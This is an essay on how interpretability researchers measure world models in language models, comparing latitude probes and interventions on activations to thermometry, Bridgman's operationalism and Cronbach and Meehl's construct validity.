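A researcher gets a latitude from an activation much as a surveyor gets a length from a rod. The likeness reflects the aim of Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model, which was to give the term an "operational meaning". They had seen heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. Their closing advice resembles Bridgman's. They write that asking whether a network "understands" its input is a recipe for misunderstanding, but that experiments can settle whether it builds a world model in their sense.

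But they don't cite Bridgman, and their definition isn't operationalist in his strict sense. They call interventions an important "validity check" on probes, which would be unnecessary if probing defined the concept it measures.

### One map or three

If we take the strict view anyway, decoding, intervention and transfer define three separate concepts, just as Bridgman wanted separate names for length measured with rods and length measured with light. A network could then have a map in one sense and lack it in another without contradiction, and the conflicting results on Othello would conflict only in their wording.

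Sometimes tests disagree because they concern separate concepts, since people do use "world model" for different things. But assuming this whenever tests disagree would stop research too early. When a network that navigates Manhattan failed one test and passed others, Beckmann and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the signal for the taxi's position weakens on long routes. If the tests had concerned separate concepts, the mixed results would have needed no such explanation.

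Decoding, intervention and transfer are more like tests of different laws involving temperature than like three thermometers. A second thermometer would correspond to a second probe, or to one of the single neurons that track location by themselves. If a thermometer in a pan of water reads 80°C, we expect the water to warm a cold spoon and to melt candle wax. If it did neither, we would doubt the thermometer. If only the wax stayed solid, we might discover that it was inside an insulated flask. A transfer test can fail for a similar reason, since the new training may not connect the new task to the map. But someone who claims that there is one map still has to explain the failure.

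Physicists also want different methods of measuring a quantity to give the same number. We could edit the model's activation for Lyon so that the probe's latitude reading moves 5° north. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the model's estimate of the distance from Lyon to a city far to the north should shrink by about 555 kilometres. If it shrank by 50 kilometres, the intervention would have worked only in the sense that the estimate moved in the right direction, and the size of the change would disagree badly with the probe.

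Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activity at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a given work "was written in 19". For a famous song, a famous film and a famous book, changing the neuron's activity could change the decade that the model predicted. The correlation and the intervention would fully agree if the values typical of works from the 1970s also made the model predict the 1970s.

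Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they can't be wrong for the same reason. An edit along a probe's own direction isn't independent of the probe. If the "latitude" direction is a blend of country labels, the probe will still predict latitude well, and an edit along that direction will make the model treat Lyon as more Scandinavian, which changes Lyon's distances roughly as predicted. Swapping in the activation of a different French town doesn't rely on the probe's direction, so agreement between that test and the probe would be stronger evidence.

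### Borrowed latitudes

The makers of early thermometers had no list of true temperatures to check their instruments against, whereas a researcher who fits a latitude probe can check it against an atlas. Surveyors had established where Lyon is long before anyone built a language model, so "46 degrees north" already has a meaning, and the probe's output gets its meaning from that existing use.

In Li and colleagues' definition, this borrowing happens in the modelling function, which maps the world to the labels. Their main example is a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The researchers who found this neuron made the network write favourable text by fixing it at one value and unfavourable text by fixing it at another. Human readers supplied the labels by judging each review's sentiment.

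A probe's readings are only as good as the labels it was trained on. Latitude labels rest on centuries of surveying, while sentiment labels rest on readers' judgments, which are more like estimating temperature by touch. Deception labels depend on the judgment of whoever decided which training examples were deceptive.

Fitting a probe also takes much more labelled data than calibrating a thermometer. Two marks, at the freezing and boiling points of water, fix a mercury thermometer's scale. A linear latitude probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights and a constant. Without a penalty on large weights, fixing these values would take at least 4,097 labelled places, so the labels can shape the probe's readings far more than the two marks can shape the thermometer's.

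Borrowing solves the problem of coordination for Lyon's actual latitude, but the researcher wants to know the latitude that the network represents Lyon as having, and nobody has a table of represented latitudes. To find the function that turns activations into represented latitudes, we would need to know some of those latitudes, and we can't get them without the function. Thermometer makers faced the same circularity when they tried to find how the height of a column of liquid depends on temperature.

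In practice, researchers avoid the circularity by using true latitudes in place of represented ones. They assume that a network trained on so much text usually represents places as being roughly where they are. This assumption is sensible for Lyon but weaker for a village that few people have written about.

As with thermometers, a standard that was good enough to start with can later lose its authority. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how this happened to teachers' opinions. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with what their teachers thought of them. But if a child now scores 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists keep the score and ask what misled the teachers. Similarly, if a probe puts a village further north than the atlas does, and the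 network's own answers about which towns lie north of the village fit the probe's reading, we should trust the probe over the atlas about where the network places the village.

### Shear the map, refit the probe

Even a perfect probe score leaves much about the activations undetermined. Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, h₁ and h₂, and four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle. Replacing h₁ with h₁ + 2h₂ and h₂ with 3h₂ in every activation stretches the plane in one direction and also slants it (a shear).

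| Town | Longitude, latitude | Activation | Activation after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 44 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | 6, 44 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| R | 2, 47 | (0, 3) | (6, 9) |
| S | 6, 47 | (4, 3) | (10, 9) |

A probe on the original activations finds

longitude = 2 + h₁, latitude = 44 + h₂

and a probe refitted to the changed activations finds

longitude = 2 + h₁ − ⅔h₂, latitude = 44 + ⅓h₂

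For town S, the second probe gives 2 + 10 − 6 = 6 and 44 + 3 = 47, as before. It also agrees with the first probe on new towns. For a town with the activation (2, 1), the first probe gives a longitude of 4 and a latitude of 45. The change turns that activation into (4, 3), and the second probe again gives 4 and 45.

This holds for any change that we can undo. If the new activation is h′ = Th + b, where T is an invertible matrix, and the old probe was Wh + c, then the probe with weights WT⁻¹ and constant c − WT⁻¹b gives exactly the old readings.

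Yet the geometry is different. In the original plane, R is 3 units from P and Q is 4 units away, so R is P's nearest neighbour. After the change, R is 10.8 units away and Q is the nearest. The angle at P has shrunk from 90 degrees to 56. Because the readings are identical, R² is too, so we can't use it to determine whether distances and angles among the activations match those on the ground.

We can also leave the activations alone and change the labels. We could measure longitude from Paris, as French mapmakers once did, use kilometres instead of degrees, or record how far each town lies to the north-east and north-west. On a flat chart like this one, a refitted probe does equally well with any of these labels. Nothing in the activations marks out Greenwich, the degree or north, so the origin, units and axes all come from the labels. With a temperature scale such as Celsius, we choose the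 zero and the unit, and with a linear probe we choose the axes as well.

The activations determine whatever stays the same under all these changes. A town halfway between two others stays halfway, parallel lines stay parallel, and the four towns still form a parallelogram. If R's activation had been on the line between those of P and Q, no linear probe could have given the correct latitude for all three. When activations have thousands of entries, the result is weaker, because a good probe score shows only that *some* flat projection of the activations has the right proportions.

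Real networks complicate this in two ways. First, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes penalise large weights. If a network squeezed latitude into a hundredth of its former range, the weights would have to be 100 times as large and the penalty would be 10,000 times as large, so the probe's score would probably fall. The score therefore depends partly on how much of the activations' variation reflects latitude. Second, later layers also take weighted sums, so they could often compute the same outputs from sheared activations if their weights were changed to suit. In Llama-2 the outputs wouldn't match exactly, because each layer rescales its input by the input's overall length. Distances between activations matter to the network only insofar as some later step responds to them.

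Gurnee and Tegmark tried to separate the network's own layout from the conversion into degrees by fitting probes to only the few directions along which activations vary most. As they added directions, the probe quickly began to put places in roughly the right order, while R² improved much more slowly. They infer that a few prominent directions hold the layout and that the remaining weights convert it into human coordinates. They suggest that future work extract the network's own coordinate system, which they guess is a mesh where each place is a combination of nearby reference points at several scales. Their inference about the layout is reasonable, but a few directions that mark continents might produce a similar gap between order and R², since putting Norway north of Nigeria improves both.

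A probe also returns a value in degrees, to any number of decimal places, whatever the activations hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Joel Michell argues that designers of psychological tests assume that attributes such as intelligence are quantitative and never seriously test whether they are. Similarly, if a network held only country labels, a difference of two degrees would mean nothing, but the probe would still return one.

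### A wrong reading or a wrong map

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe every number in a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere. A recorded activation has essentially no random error, unlike a thermometer reading. However, only the 4,096 numbers are measured this exactly, not the latitude inferred from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the features a network uses in its computations to subatomic particles, which scientists had to posit before they could find them.

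Reading an activation also differs from measuring a kettle's temperature because a network can be mistaken about where a village is, whereas a kettle can't be mistaken about its temperature. A reading can therefore be wrong in two ways. The probe may misread the activation, which is an instrument error, or it may correctly read an activation that misplaces the village, which is a misrepresentation. Suppose the true latitude of a village is 45.0°, and an old gazetteer put it 0.9°, or a hundred kilometres, too far north.

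| Where the network places it | Probe's reading | Scored error | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.9° | 45.9° | 0.9° | The network's map |
| 45.0° | 45.9° | 0.9° | The probe |
| 45.9° | 45.0° | 0° | Both |

Nobody can look up the entries in the first column, and R² depends only on the third column. The last row is the most problematic because two errors cancel and the result looks perfect. This could easily happen, since researchers fit probes to match the atlas rather than the gazetteer.

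Some instrument errors are predictable. A probe fitted by least squares gives readings that are, on average, closer to the mean than the true values are. On the data used for the fitting, their distance from the mean is on average R² times the true distance. If the mean latitude is 30° and R² is 0.88, towns at 60° north will get an average reading of about 30 + 0.88 × 30, or 56.4°. Anyone who took these readings at face value would attribute the southward shift of 400 kilometres to the network, when it comes from the fitting.

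We need evidence from outside the probe to tell which kind of error we have. We could ask the model whether the village lies north of a town at 45.5°, or correct the activation and see whether the model's answers improve. We could also test whether the reading changes with the network's state. Some realists say that an ammeter is reliable because its needle would have pointed elsewhere if the current had been different. Similarly, a good probe's reading should change whenever the network starts placing the village somewhere else, for instance after we add to the prompt that the gazetteer was wrong.

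Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes comparing instruments with one another. The study fitted two linear models that estimate air temperature from other sensors. Both received humidity readings, and each also had sensors that the other lacked. On later data, their errors were about the same size, they coped equally well with added noise, and their estimates of their own uncertainty were comparably good. By the usual standards they were interchangeable. But the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the temperature, so they weren't measuring it in the same way. Žliobaitė calls the missing property *measurement stability*. If m₁ and m₂ are any two models that count as legitimate versions of the same instrument, then for every observation o,

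m₁(o) ≈ m₂(o)

apart from harmless changes of scale. Regnault had asked much the same of thermometers.

Žliobaitė holds that when two such models disagree, we cannot declare one valid and the other invalid, because the measurement isn't well defined. That seems too strict for air temperature, since we could use the thermometer readings in the dataset to check which model was further off. It fits probes better, because we have no independent measurement of the latitude a network represents. We could still fit two probes to different sets of places and compare their readings of the same new activations. If they disagreed more and more towards the poles, at least one would be misreading the network. Retraining the whole network is a different test, because the two networks may actually represent the same village in different locations.

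Agreement between the probes would be less informative, since both would be pulled towards the average and both would rely on the assumption that the network is usually right. Žliobaitė warns interpretability researchers that accurate predictions under changed conditions don't show that a learned feature corresponds to a stable quantity.

### Construct validity

Researchers have long disagreed about what a probe's score measures. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people take a good score to mean that the representation is of high quality, or that the information in it is readable or extractable. The review describes some of these conclusions as better supported than others. Psychologists had faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, for which no reference like an atlas gives the correct values.

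Cronbach and Meehl's answer was *construct validity*. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that we suppose people have and that affects their test results. It gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect it with other constructs and, at some points, with things we can observe. A test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as those laws imply.

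In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. This matters as much as the other results because it makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

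Cronbach and Meehl's view lies between operationalism and realism. Unlike operationalists, they don't identify an attribute with any one test. Physicists likewise speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in the laboratory, although no single procedure measures both, because theory connects the two measurements. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, a realist, takes the stricter view that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For Cronbach and Meehl, we adopt a construct because it works in the theory, and we never prove it correct.

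Their treatment of hunger also shows a limit of the comparison with physics. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since a rat's last meal, but two rats that ate at the same time may not be equally hungry if one has spent the night running. Hunger plays a role in the rat, however the experimenter defines the word. A rod's length plays no such role for the rod, so an account of length could reasonably focus on what physicists mean by it. Defining "the network's latitude" as the output of a certain probe gives the phrase a clear meaning for other researchers, but leaves open whether the activation works as a latitude for the layers that receive it.

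Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends Cronbach and Meehl's approach for tests of AI systems. To test reasoning, for example, we should first write down how it relates to other abilities, perhaps starting from an established theory of human abilities. Reasoning scores should then rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have very poor working memory, which conflicts with the theory. Either the tests are bad or the human theory doesn't fit these systems. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because their design is still immature. Researchers can give the same model hundreds of tests, more easily than they could with a person.

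Even so, the expected relations can be unstable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes language models that score low on extraversion in a questionnaire and then write highly extraverted answers to open-ended questions. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority tells participants to give a learner electric shocks, models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models given no personality prompt. A test based on word associations rather than self-description did predict the tone of what models wrote, with correlations above 0.85.

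We would write down the laws for a map in a network before fitting a probe. If an edit moves Lyon's represented latitude north, the model should predict longer June days there, and if the edit moves Lyon past Paris, the model should answer that Lyon is north of Paris. Its answers on unrelated matters shouldn't change. Cronbach and Meehl also warn against a fit that is too good. Older children do better on intelligence tests, but a question whose results correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect as a measure of intelligence. Likewise, if a probe's readings for cities followed the average latitude of each country almost perfectly, we should suspect that the probe detects a city's country rather than its latitude.

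A failed prediction doesn't show what is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl note that if two tests of one construct don't correlate as expected, either test may be bad, or the construct may be. When Othello networks pass the intervention test but do badly at transfer, the intervention results may be misleading, the transfer test may have failed to engage the board representation, or "having a model of the board" may not be one property. Freiesleben's advice to suspect the test first has some support here, because Park showed that fine-tuning can bypass a map the network has.

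Freiesleben rejects Borsboom's standard for language models as too demanding, since nobody has found an internal mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning. Interpretability findings concern narrow matters, such as facts about Paris or the addition of numbers. But a claim about where a network places Lyon, or which squares it marks as occupied, is equally narrow. People who study networks can also set an attribute to a chosen value and see whether the scores follow, which psychologists can rarely do. Researchers edited Othello-GPT's representation of single discs, and its moves changed as predicted. Claims about an activation therefore don't have to rest on correlations alone.

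Freiesleben also reports another objection from Borsboom, that a nomological network gives a term meaning by relating it to other terms but doesn't make the term refer to a real thing. This is a serious limitation in the case of Lyon. The neural network trained on books about an invented country laid out like France would also pass every test of construct validity, but its map wouldn't be a map of France.
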